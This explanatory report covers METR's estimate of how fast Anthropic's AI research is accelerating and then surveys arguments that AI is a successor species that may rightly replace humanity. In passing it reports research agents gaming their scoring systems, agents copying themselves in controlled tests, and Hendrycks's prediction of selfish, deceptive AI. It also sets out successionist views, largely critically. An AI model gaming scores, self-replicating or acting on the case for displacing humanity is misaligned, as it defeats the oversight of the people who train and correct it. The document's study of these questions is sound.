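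Three models that Anthropic had not released made a big difference to this result. They finished training between July and October, and METR dated them by when most employees could use them. They make a lasting increase in the speed of progress look more likely than a single large jump with Claude Mythos followed by a return to normal. Someone who looked only at public models could still argue for the single jump, because the two are hard to tell apart at first. Suppose a company's score normally rises by 10 points a year. If one unusual model adds another 9, the score rises by 19 points that year, just as it would if the company had become 1.9 times as fast, but it rises by only 10 the year after.

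METR's confidence interval covers only part of the uncertainty in the estimate. It allows for error in each model's score but not for the choice of models or the method of analysis.

| Estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models are improving | Factor |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same data under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| An analysis that includes models from all developers | 1.4 |
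| METR's overall judgement for October 2026 | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

Brinsa reports that the estimate in the second row moves across this range when METR changes its assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, and that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. METR also based its overall judgement partly on internal evidence that it cannot publish, and not everyone on the team agreed with that judgement.

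### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI. Nobody ran an experiment in which some of Anthropic's teams worked without AI, so METR had to weigh AI against other possible causes.

Larger training runs generally produce better models, so more computing power could have explained why progress sped up. METR is confident that it can rule this out, because it found that Anthropic's training compute had not started growing faster. More chips may still have contributed to progress at the old rate.

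Other causes of the speed-up are harder to separate from AI. One person METR interviewed said hiring was probably the biggest reason for it, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much was due to AI. METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's part has grown since then. Its interviews and surveys are consistent with AI having doubled the pace, but the surveys are weak, so the 80% is mostly a judgement by people who saw a lot of private evidence.

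If the contributions add up, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9 (0.8 × 0.9). Anthropic would have reached 1.18 times its old rate without AI, so AI would have raised the pace by a factor of about 1.6 (1.9 ÷ 1.18). If the contributions multiply, AI's factor is 1.9 to the power of 0.8, or about 1.7. Both results are rough because the 1.9 is an average since October 2025, while the 80% describes October 2026.

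Most of this gain came from AI helping people with research, rather than doing research by itself. METR heard only of "signs of life" that AI could soon make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. So AI development can speed up a lot while people still direct it, as the Amdahl example of a modest gain on most of the work suggests.

### The factor of two in Anthropic's safety rules

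A doubling of speed also matters because Anthropic uses it to assess the risk from automated research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company said in August that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI.

Anthropic was less certain in the private version of that risk report. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that the true factor could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the main indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's verdict that the public version "overall understates"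 the acceleration.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who describes the investigation as her colleagues' work, went further. She interpreted their findings and Anthropic's safety policy to mean that the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

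The two doublings have different baselines. Anthropic's August statement compares its research with the same research done without AI, while METR's estimate compares Anthropic's progress in October 2026 with its progress from March 2024 to October 2025. If AI accounts for a factor of 1.6 or 1.7 in METR's comparison, Anthropic could be moving twice as fast as it used to without AI having doubled its speed. But staff were already using some AI in the earlier period. If it had made them 1.2 times as fast then, its total effect by October 2026 would be about 1.9 to 2.0 (1.2 × 1.6 or 1.7). All of these estimates are too uncertain to show whether AI has doubled Anthropic's speed yet.

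### Reasons to doubt the estimate

Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR says the public must therefore rely on its judgement much more than is ideal.

Anthropic's Sam McCandlish agrees with many of METR's conclusions, though he says it is hard to tell exactly how much AI is speeding up the company's research. He defends the removals on safety as well as commercial grounds, saying that helping other developers go faster would worsen the risks that concern METR. This is a serious argument, but it also means that outsiders will see less of the evidence for rapid acceleration as that evidence gets stronger. According to ETV Bharat, McCandlish promised on 5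 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, covering the pace of progress and where the company stands against its safety policy.

Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety research and making models more capable, midway through the project and before METR had reached a conclusion. Bot Mutiny adds that one member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access to companies by criticising the removals.

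The choice of benchmarks could make the acceleration look larger than it is. The index mostly covers well-specified tasks that software or a language model can grade, and progress on them may not carry over to messier work, such as choosing what to investigate. Anthropic's models now score near the maximum on many of the benchmarks, which leaves less room to measure further gains.

The comparison period is another concern, because an ordinary year after October 2025 would look fast if Anthropic had been unusually slow before then or if the index had understated its earlier models. The analysis that includes other developers' models gives a lower figure of 1.4, which somewhat supports this concern. METR suggests that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

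METR could also be underestimating the acceleration. Some growth rates have risen further in recent months, more automation could increase the pace again, and the index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

Revenue is also a flawed measure of those effects. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in 2026 when he wrote. But OpenAI's revenue has been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's 10-fold, so the combined growth rate rises as Anthropic becomes a larger part of the total, even if neither company's growth speeds up.

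### Which earlier doubts still stand

Many researchers had expected a smaller effect. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi recalls that METR's team did not expect substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Six weeks before thezvi wrote, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5.

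METR's findings suggest that Greenblatt's range is too low, but they don't rule it out. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic were improving its models 1.3 times as fast as before. If AI accounted for 80% of that 0.3 gain, AI alone would have made improvement 1.24 times as fast. Anthropic's figure of at least 1.5 fits METR's central estimates better.

The new evidence weakens the view that Anthropic made one jump with Mythos and then returned to its old pace, because that view was based only on released models. It does much less to support the staff's very large productivity figures. A company could improve its models twice as fast without each employee being 4 or 12 times as productive, so Redwood Research's objection to taking such figures literally still applies.

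### Whether the pace will keep rising

METR had not expected a clear acceleration in AI progress. Each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last, and progress depends heavily on computing power. Without faster growth in training compute, acceleration would therefore require a remarkable increase in another input, which may now be AI labour.

Whether AI labour makes progress keep accelerating depends on how fast research gets harder. Suppose each new model makes research 20% faster. If each improvement of the same size takes 10% more work than the last, it will take about 8% less time (1.1 / 1.2), and progress will keep speeding up. If it takes 30% more work, it will take about 8% more time (1.3 / 1.2), and progress will slow even though AI is helping more each time.

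METR looked for limits in algorithms, data, and the computing power for training and experiments, and saw no evidence of significant ones that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident in its current view. thezvi goes further, writing that there are no clear bottlenecks and that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR's finding supports this less than it seems to, because failing to find a bottleneck in 11 weeks doesn't show that none exists. Anthropic also removed the analysis that would let readers judge how thoroughly METR looked.

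Amdahl's law gives one reason to expect a bottleneck. If AI speeds up only the work that takes up 55% of a model's development time, the whole process can be at most about 2.2 times as fast, however good the agents are. A larger speedup would require AI to shorten the other 45% too, for instance by choosing experiments better, so that researchers need fewer of them and spend less time waiting for chips.

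Todd extends the trend in Anthropic's automation index and projects that Claude will lead the company's research in mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. The forecast assumes AI will take over the hardest work, including choosing what to try, as quickly as it has taken over coding and monitoring.

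## Whether AI could count as a successor species

If AI did all the work of making new models, each model would produce the next, a little as parents produce children. Some writers conclude that AI is a new species, or is turning into one, and that it will take humanity's place. The idea is much older than computers and dates from the years just after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859.

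### Who has made the claim

In June 1863 Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand, published a letter in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, under the name Cellarius. *Darwin Among the Machines* describes machines as a new kingdom of life beside the animals and plants. Butler traced the watch's descent from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and suggested that machines had developed through their usefulness to people as animals had through natural selection. He wrote that people were creating their own successors, and would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He expected the machines to be kind, because they would still need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones, but he ended by calling for every machine to be destroyed.

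It is hard to know how seriously Butler meant this. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, part of a history of the idea of self-reproducing machines, notes that commentators disagree about whether he wanted to support Darwin's theory or criticise it.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the idea its modern form in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He predicted that machines would match people within a century and then far surpass them, and he thought people could be proud of such descendants. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, presented the same prospect as a danger in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argued that companies and armed forces under competitive pressure will keep whichever AI systems help them win and give those systems increasing power. He expected the most successful systems to be selfish and deceptive.

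Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft told a TED audience in 2024 that AI was best understood as something like a new digital species, but he asked them not to take the metaphor too literally.

Richard Sutton, who won computing's Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks succession is inevitable. He gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a four-step argument: no government or organisation can impose one view of how to run the world, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time. He made the same case at a conference in September 2025, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025).

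Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, wants people to build what he calls a "worthy successor", an AI so valuable that they would want it to replace them. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium he held on the subject in New York in September 2025. Employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Vox calls the view highly influential, but nobody has surveyed how many people in the industry hold it. Faggella told a dissenting speaker that he was probably in the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him.

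### What AI is, what it will do and what it should do

These writers make three separate claims: that AI is already a species or something like one, that it will displace people, and that it ought to.

| Writer | Is AI a species already? | Will AI displace people? | Should it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butler | Yes, part of a new kingdom of life | Yes, "in the course of ages" | No, people should destroy the machines |
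| Moravec | Not yet | Yes | People can be proud of it |
| Hendrycks | No, but natural selection will shape it | Probably, unless people prevent it | No |
| Suleyman | Only as a metaphor | Not claimed | Not claimed |
| Sutton | No, people design it | Yes, or technologically augmented humans will | People should welcome it |
| Faggella | Not claimed | Humanity cannot stay as it is | Yes, if the AI is worthy |

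Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. The smallpox virus evolved and reproduced for centuries, but nobody considered it humanity's heir. An asteroid could wipe people out without being alive. In a chapter George Eliot published in 1879, machines supersede humanity but have no consciousness, so the world is worse off and nobody is left "even to enjoy the silence".

In *Artificial Intelligence will not Replace Humans but Could Destroy Them*, Xie (2025) accepts that a sufficiently advanced AI might be a new artificial species, but denies that it could replace people and fears that they will misuse it so badly that it destroys them. He thinks AI can't replace people because it is one small part of automation, which also needs sensors and machinery, and because a language model cannot directly affect the physical world. The point about language models is weaker now that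 AI agents can operate software, but the point about automation still matters because AI depends on a great deal of hardware that it doesn't make.

Sutton argues that AI could displace people, but even if he is right, that would not make AI a species in the biological sense. He told Patel that the universe is moving from an age of replicators to an age of design. Replicators, such as plants and people, copy themselves without understanding how they work. In the age of design, he said, AIs may design other AIs without replicating.

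His argument depends most on its fourth step, which has the least support. The most intelligent people do not generally run countries, and an intelligent system might not try to gain power. Many researchers expect it would, because staying in operation and having resources are useful for almost any goal. This argument is called instrumental convergence. The philosopher Maarten Boudry objects, in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), that it relies on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are related.

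Sutton's conclusion is also broad enough to come true if people used AI to augment their own minds and nobody was replaced. In older slides, Sutton gave a 10% chance that human-level AI would never arrive, which is hard to reconcile with the outcome being inevitable.

### The argument from evolution

The best descriptive case for treating AI as something like a species starts from how developers make models:

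1. Models differ from one another.
2. New models take on traits from older ones.
3. Some models leave more copies or successors than others because of their traits.
4. Models do a growing share of the work of making their successors.
5. So models evolve, and people control that evolution less and less.

In 1970, the biologist Richard Lewontin set out the conditions behind the first three premises. A population evolves by natural selection if its members vary, if offspring resemble their parents, and if some variants leave more offspring than others. He did not restrict the conditions to genes or cells, so they can apply to programs.

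All three conditions have to hold for the same trait. If fast rabbits have more young, but their young are no faster than average, the next generation will be no faster. Plant and animal breeders express this as

R = h² × S

In the breeder's equation, R = h²S, S is how far the chosen parents exceed the average, h² is the heritability, or the share of that advantage their offspring inherit on average, and R is the resulting change in the average. Suppose a developer tests a batch of models that average 60 points and builds the next batch from a subset that averages 70, so S is 10. If the heritability is 0.5, the next batch will average 65. If it is zero, the next batch will average 60, the same as the first.

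Applying this to Claude requires deciding what counts as an individual. A running copy is a poor candidate. Copies of the same version share all their parameters and differ only in their instructions and what users have told them. A copy that does well does not usually lead to more copies of itself, and it leaves nothing behind unless it saves notes or Anthropic trains on its output.

A version, such as Claude Opus 4.8, is a better candidate. Versions vary, and some multiply more than others, because Anthropic can run a popular version on more chips and retire an old one. Whether versions meet the condition of heredity is doubtful. Copying the parameter file gives a perfect duplicate, which is heredity without variation. A new version that starts from fresh parameters inherits from earlier ones only indirectly, through text that older models wrote, through distillation, which can carry over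 preferences that nobody intended, and through code and methods that Anthropic's staff reuse. Much of this is more like a team writing a new edition of its textbook than a parent having a child. Outsiders can't tell how strong the inheritance is, because Anthropic does not publish a full account of how it made each version.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, the coding agent that edits its own program, fits Lewontin's conditions much better. Its versions differ, each is an edited copy of its parent, and versions with high test scores are more likely to have descendants. It evolves in the ordinary sense of the word, but nobody would call this small research program a successor to humanity, so meeting Lewontin's conditions is not enough to make an AI system a successor species.

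The fourth premise is true, since Claude writes most of Anthropic's code and leads about a quarter of its research tasks. But the conclusion does not follow from it, because an AI can do the work of reproduction without deciding which AIs reproduce. When Claude rewrote Bun, one engineer decided what it should write and whether to keep the result. An AI could build its successor from start to finish while people chose which version to continue, just as a breeder chooses which animals reproduce even though the animals conceive and give birth on their own.

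### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out what a machine would need in order to build a copy of itself. His design has a constructor (A), which can build any machine from a description, a copier (B), which duplicates a description without acting on it, and a controller (C). It reproduces in three steps:

1. The controller has the constructor build the machine that the description specifies.
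2. It has the copier duplicate the description.
3. It puts the duplicate into the new machine and sets that machine going.

If φ(A + B + C) is a description of the constructor, copier and controller themselves, then the complete machine

(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C)

produces another of exactly the same kind, which can do the same again.

The machine uses the description twice, once as instructions and once as something to copy. Otherwise, a description of the whole machine would have to contain a description of itself, which would contain another, and so on without end. Cells solve the problem similarly, by following their genes to make proteins and separately copying the DNA. The design also allows changes to accumulate. If the copier makes an error that doesn't break the machine, its offspring and all their descendants inherit the altered description.

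In Claude's case, the parameter file serves as the description, and any computer can copy it. Software and chips turn the file into a working system, but the file does not describe how to build those chips or the power stations that supply them. Companies such as Nvidia, Google and Amazon design the chips, and specialised factories, mostly in Taiwan, make them with equipment from suppliers around the world. AI helps with some of this work, for example through AlphaEvolve's contributions to chip design at Google, but no AI system runs the whole process.

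Von Neumann allowed his self-reproducing machine to collect finished parts from its surroundings, and animals also depend on oxygen and vitamins that other organisms make. If computer chips count as finished parts, a program that copies its own files to another computer and starts them has reproduced, as computer worms did in the 1980s. AI agents have become better at copying themselves in controlled tests, though when researchers reported these results, they judged the agents unlikely to succeed outside such tests.

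Whether chips count matters little to whether AI could spread for a while, but a great deal to whether it could outlast people. If a tenth of the world's working chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, about 35% would still work after ten years, and the electricity would probably fail long before then. Butler saw the same weakness in steam engines. He wrote that until machines had reproductive organs of a kind he could hardly imagine, they would be as badly off without people as people would be without animals, or worse.

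Samuel Butler answered his own objection in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*. Clover needs bees to pollinate it, and only some ants in a colony breed, yet nobody says that clover and ants do not reproduce. Machines already made other machines, and a group of them might reproduce together even if no single one could. By that reasoning, Claude, the chip factories and Anthropic could form one reproducing system. But that system includes many thousands of people, and it can hardly replace humanity while it depends on people to function.

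### Which kind of species

Biologists define species in several ways. In Ernst Mayr's definition, the best known, a species is a group of populations whose members can breed with one another but not with other groups. Taken literally, this excludes Claude, which has no sexes and no offspring in the usual sense. But it also excludes bacteria, most of which reproduce by dividing, and biologists still name bacterial species. Failing to meet Mayr's definition is therefore only weak evidence that Claude isn't a species.

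AI models have a loose parallel to interbreeding. Developers can sometimes combine two models by averaging their parameters, and this generally works only if both came from the same starting model. Subliminal learning also passes traits much more readily between related models than between unrelated ones. But developers can also train a model on the answers of an unrelated one, so model families are not separated by a barrier like the one that prevents cats and dogs from interbreeding.

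Other definitions focus on descent. The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson defined a species as a lineage, a line of ancestors and descendants that evolves separately from other lineages and has its own role and tendencies. This definition suits AI better because models can be arranged in a family tree, but the branches are hard to keep separate. If Anthropic's accusations of copying are right, its rivals' models may have inherited part of Claude. Every developer also trains on web text, which contains the output of every popular chatbot, and engineers take methods with them when they change employers.

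Bacteria also mix their lineages by picking up useful genes, such as those for antibiotic resistance, from quite different bacteria. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this to an AI that works out which function it needs to survive, finds code for it and adds the code to itself. Biologists trace ancestry despite this mixing by comparing genes that bacteria rarely exchange. Outsiders tracing a model's ancestry mostly have to rely on its name, which is a poor guide because Anthropic could build a model from scratch and call it Claude.

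AI systems belong to many separate lineages. A chess program, a weather model and Claude share some mathematics but no recent ancestor. If the word "species" applied to AI at all, it would apply to separate families of models. Most of these families depend on companies that compete with one another, which does not fit the picture of one new species facing humanity.

### Breeding or natural selection

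The philosophers Boudry and Simon Friederich object to Hendrycks's argument that companies breed AI. According to the abstract reproduced in Quillette, they borrow a scheme from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. The more intelligent planners direct it, the less it resembles the evolution of wild animals. A developer selects models for traits that it and its customers want, which may include obedience and gentleness. Competition between dog breeders has not made spaniels aggressive, and even ruthless competition between companies need not favour selfish models.

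One answer to the objection is that organisms can rely completely on others and still be evolving species. Maize cannot scatter its own seed because the kernels stay on a cob inside a husk. Domestic silk moths can barely fly. A virus needs a living cell to copy it.

| | What passes on traits | Where variation comes from | Who or what selects | What others supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude versions | Parameters, training data, code and methods | Changes by staff and by Claude | Anthropic and its customers | Chips, electricity, engineers |
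| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's program | Edits by the agent | A test that researchers chose | A language model and computers |
| Maize | Genes | Mutation and crossing | Farmers, weather and pests | People to sow it |
| Influenza virus | Genes | Copying errors and gene swaps | Immune systems and chances to spread | Living cells |

The examples show that something can depend on others and still be a species or evolve. They don't show that Claude is escaping control, because something can depend on others whether or not they control it. Influenza depends entirely on hosts that don't choose which strains do well, while maize depends on farmers who decide which plants to sow. Claude is much closer to maize. Maize has spread over enormous areas by being useful to people, a great evolutionary success that has not displaced the farmers.

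Breeders also get traits they did not intend. If users give higher ratings to answers that flatter them, a developer that selects for high ratings will produce models that flatter. Some of Anthropic's research agents raised their scores by exploiting the scoring system, and a developer that kept the highest scorers without checking how they got their scores would select for cheating. The domestication argument therefore holds only as long as developers notice such traits and select against them.

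Domesticated animals can also go wild, and Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger. Evolutionary thinkers disagree mostly about how near that is. *Evolvable AI*, a 2026 paper by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and control erodes. Müller studies the evolution of viruses, Steels is an AI researcher, and Szathmáry is a theoretical biologist known for his work on the major steps in the history of life.

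Researchers report that selfish replication in open environments reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple digital systems. In a famous case from the early 1990s, called Tierra, the ecologist Thomas Ray filled a simulated computer with short programs that copied themselves, with occasional errors. Before long, shorter programs appeared that had lost their own copying instructions and used their neighbours'. Nobody had designed these programs and they had no intelligence, so this danger doesn't depend on AI reaching human-level intelligence. But Ray built Tierra so that programs could copy themselves freely, and it can't show how likely such conditions are to arise among commercial models.

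AI could also evolve much faster than organisms do. An animal's genes do not carry what it learns, and useful mutations arise by chance. An AI system could pass on acquired skills directly and improve itself by design, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's account of the paper. Darwin's predecessor Lamarck proposed that acquired traits are inherited, and *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes Lamarckian and agent-directed evolution in AI from the Darwinian kind. Szathmáry warned that evolvable AI might "replace or at least dominate humans" if people fail to act. But this faster evolution is also more directed, and Boudry and Friederich's argument implies that the direction matters more than the speed as long as people provide it.

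Boudry replied in the same journal that the paper overstates how close a dangerous Darwinian regime is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in *Reply to Boudry* with the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. This is a good reason to control the copying of AI systems now, but it doesn't address Boudry's point about how likely the harm is.

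In a third letter, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) suggest how to make the disagreement easier to settle. They say that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until somebody turns it into measurable thresholds. They want developers to assess how evolvable a deployed system is, including the agents and tools around the model. Claude's parameters inside Anthropic would presumably score low on that test. Models whose parameters anyone can download would score higher, since their developers can't recall the copies or control what other people breed from them.

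### Merger instead of replacement

Butler had changed his mind about machines by 1865, when he described them in another letter to The Press as additions to the human body, like extra limbs, that had changed how people evolved. Some biologists now treat AI in a similar way. Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith identified a few major transitions in the history of life, such as single cells joining into multicellular organisms. QOSHE's *Evolvable AI*, a commentary on the 2026 paper, puts the number of transitions so far at seven or eight in nearly four billion years.

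In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey asks whether people and AI could go through such a transition. He separates transitions that change only how information is stored and transmitted from those that also create a new, higher-level unit of selection. The invention of writing would be a transition of the first kind. The second kind produced the complex cell, which began when two microbes that had lived separately merged. Neither microbe's descendants can now reproduce without the other's.

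For people and AI to merge in that sense, their reproduction would have to be linked. A person's AI would persist only if that person had descendants, who would inherit it. Nothing like this exists. Millions of people use the same version of Claude, and Anthropic can retire it without affecting anyone's chances of having children. At present AI fits Rainey's description of a change in how information is stored and transmitted, which does not create a new kind of individual.

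Sam Altman of OpenAI described a looser merger in 2017, writing that people would be the first species to design its own descendants. He thought people could either fade into an evolutionary side branch or merge successfully with machines. The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* contrasts this with his May 2026 statement that OpenAI wants to build tools to "augment and elevate people", and expresses doubt that everyone would get the chance to merge.

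### The ethical case for succession

Successionism is the AI researcher Andrew Critch's name for the view that AI may rightly replace humanity. Its supporters usually start from the idea that moral value is not limited to one species. In 2015, Google cofounder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of speciesism for wanting to put humans ahead of digital minds. According to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, the physicist Max Tegmark recalled Page calling digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution.

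Faggella told his symposium that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity happens to carry it. He thinks that if AI could carry it further and have experiences far better than any human's, people should let it. A researcher from a large AI company told Vox's reporter that he would accept human extinction, because models learn from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on in them.

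Sutton also argues from fairness. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports his view that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves, and that people should not resist their rise. He told Patel that people should avoid feeling entitled to a good position because they were here first, and that they can choose whether to regard AIs as their offspring. In *The future of AI*, a lecture abstract, he urges people to embrace AI "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

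Much of this can be true even if AI should not replace humans. If some AI systems are conscious, people may owe them decent treatment, as they do animals, but people can treat a being well without handing the world over to it and dying out. Faggella also has to show that humans would use up resources that AI would use better, because new minds with wonderful experiences would add value to the universe even if people were still in it.

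The argument also assumes that the successor would have experiences. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* sets three conditions for accepting AI as a successor: it should be conscious, consist of distinct individuals, and care about things like art, science and philosophy. Its author doubts that minds like today's models need consciousness, and nobody has a reliable test for it in a model. Wrongly accepting an AI successor as conscious would be a permanent mistake, and could leave the world George Eliot imagined, in which machines carry on without consciousness.

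Patel accepted all four of Sutton's steps but did not share his enthusiasm. He said that calling AIs our offspring would not be enough to make their rule welcome, because the Nazis were human too, and people would rightly worry about handing power to a future generation of them. Parents do not dictate their children's careers, but they do try to give them good values. Sutton doubted that there are values everyone can agree on, though he did say that change should be voluntary, not imposed. That condition would be hard to meet, because Vox expects most people to find the successionists' answers repugnant, and replacing humanity would then have to be imposed on them.

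A different reply questions whether people need to justify their survival at all. The AI researcher Nina Panickssery has argued against successionism on Substack, and several other writers have published replies to it. Opponents often say that things have value only to someone, and that no cosmic viewpoint exists from which people could be worth less than a machine. Parents do not have to prove that their child is better than other children before they protect it, and people may likewise want humanity to continue without proving that it is the best possible carrier of value.

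Successionists can answer that the people of 10,000 years from now may be as strange to us as any AI, so loyalty to distant descendants is no more natural than loyalty to machines. Vox's reporter, who opposes successionism, concedes that humans have always changed and that the usual defence of humanity as it is now gives little guidance about which changes to accept. But someone can accept slow change in which each generation has some say without accepting replacement within a lifetime by systems that a few companies own.

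Leaders of the large AI companies publicly reject succession. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in November 2026 that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared government by AI to autocracy, which he would oppose even if it made better decisions. Zvi quotes him in *Being Against Handoverism* and confirms that this matches his other public statements.

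Zvi doubts that such intentions will be enough. He thinks any plan to build AI far more capable than people ends with AI in charge or with something worse or unstable, and the only alternative he knows of is not to build it. Gregory Stock (2026), in *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, is less worried because he expects AI to keep people around for their usefulness, much as Butler expected in 1863. That protection would last only while AI needed people to make its chips and keep its power on.

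## The argument that such claims are rhetoric

Some critics reject the premise of the debate about whether succession would be good. They argue that phrases such as "AI builds itself" and "a new digital species" mostly help companies raise money, and that people who are terrified by these phrases have accepted the sales pitch as much as those who are thrilled.

The critics object to the words people use for programs, the way those words leave out workers, people's assumptions about what kind of thing AI is, and the motives of whoever makes the claims. These objections need separate answers, because a company with a strong motive to exaggerate could still report a correct number.

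### Words that assume the answer

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) made fun of his fellow AI researchers for naming parts of their programs after human abilities, a habit he called wishful mnemonics. A programmer who labels a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what he was supposed to show, and he is more likely to fool himself than anyone else. McDermott suggested renaming the loop G0034 and then trying to convince someone that G0034 does any part of understanding.

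Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, found the habit still common 45 years later. An IBM executive claimed that the company's Watson program could read all the world's health-care texts in seconds, and a DeepMind researcher described when the Go-playing program AlphaGo "thought" it would win. Mitchell argues that such words can mislead the public and can also shape how experts see their own systems, even if engineers use them only as shorthand and know that their programs don't think as people do.

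The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a better defence in the 1970s, arguing that it makes sense to describe a chess program as wanting to win if this helps people predict its moves. By that standard AlphaGo had the goal of winning, because an opponent who assumed so could anticipate its play. The standard doesn't support saying that AlphaGo enjoyed winning, because assuming so wouldn't help anyone predict its moves.

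The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna would rather drop words that make AI sound human. In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, they call chatbots synthetic text extruding machines. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) deny that AI makes mistakes or answers questions, and argue that describing it in human terms can hide how different these systems are from human thinking. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains why such language is tempting. Readers normally take language as a sign of what a person believes or intends, so a fluent chatbot seems to have beliefs and intentions too.

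A ban this strict makes some facts hard to report. When tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic started crashing, Claude found the debugging setting responsible. Someone who couldn't use the word "found" might write that an engineer ran a program whose output contained the setting's name. That description would also fit a search tool that listed every setting and left the engineer with days of work.

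*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) describes a subtler problem, which it calls glosslighting. A speaker uses a familiar word in a narrow technical sense, the audience hears the everyday sense, and the speaker can point to the technical one if anyone objects. One example in the paper is an earlier paper on "chain-of-thought" prompting, which has a model write out intermediate steps before its answer. The prompting paper leaves open whether the model is actually reasoning, but its title describes the method as one that "elicits reasoning".

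LaCroix and colleagues call the ambiguity strategic when its effects are foreseeable and institutions reward it, and they do not claim that every such speaker means to deceive. But they apply the charge to so many of the field's terms, including "language model", that it does little to identify the worst cases.

"Successor" is one of the more ambiguous terms in these claims. To an engineer, Claude's successor is the next version of Claude. A reader who has seen warnings about human extinction may take the same word to mean something that will take humanity's place.

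McDermott's renaming test separates these claims quite well. Anthropic could replace "leads" with the label "AL4" without changing the definition or the 26% figure. If Suleyman had to replace "species" with the label "G0034", he would have to list what AI systems can do, and that list would not cover succession.

Ireson-Paine's *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* summarises another of McDermott's complaints, about researchers who identify the faults in version one of a program and then behave as though version two already existed. People who forecast full recursive self-improvement sometimes do the same when they treat the abilities AI still lacks as items on a to-do list. McDermott admitted to the faults he mocked and ended by calling most people in AI responsible. He was accusing them of sloppy thinking, which is a much milder charge than deliberate deception.

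### The people out of sight

Work described as done "without humans" can depend on people the customer can't see, as the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri argued in their 2019 book *Ghost Work*. They begin with an Uber driver who has shaved off his beard, so his selfie no longer matches the photo on file. The software can't determine whether he is the same man, so a woman in Hyderabad compares the two pictures, and the driver never learns that she exists.

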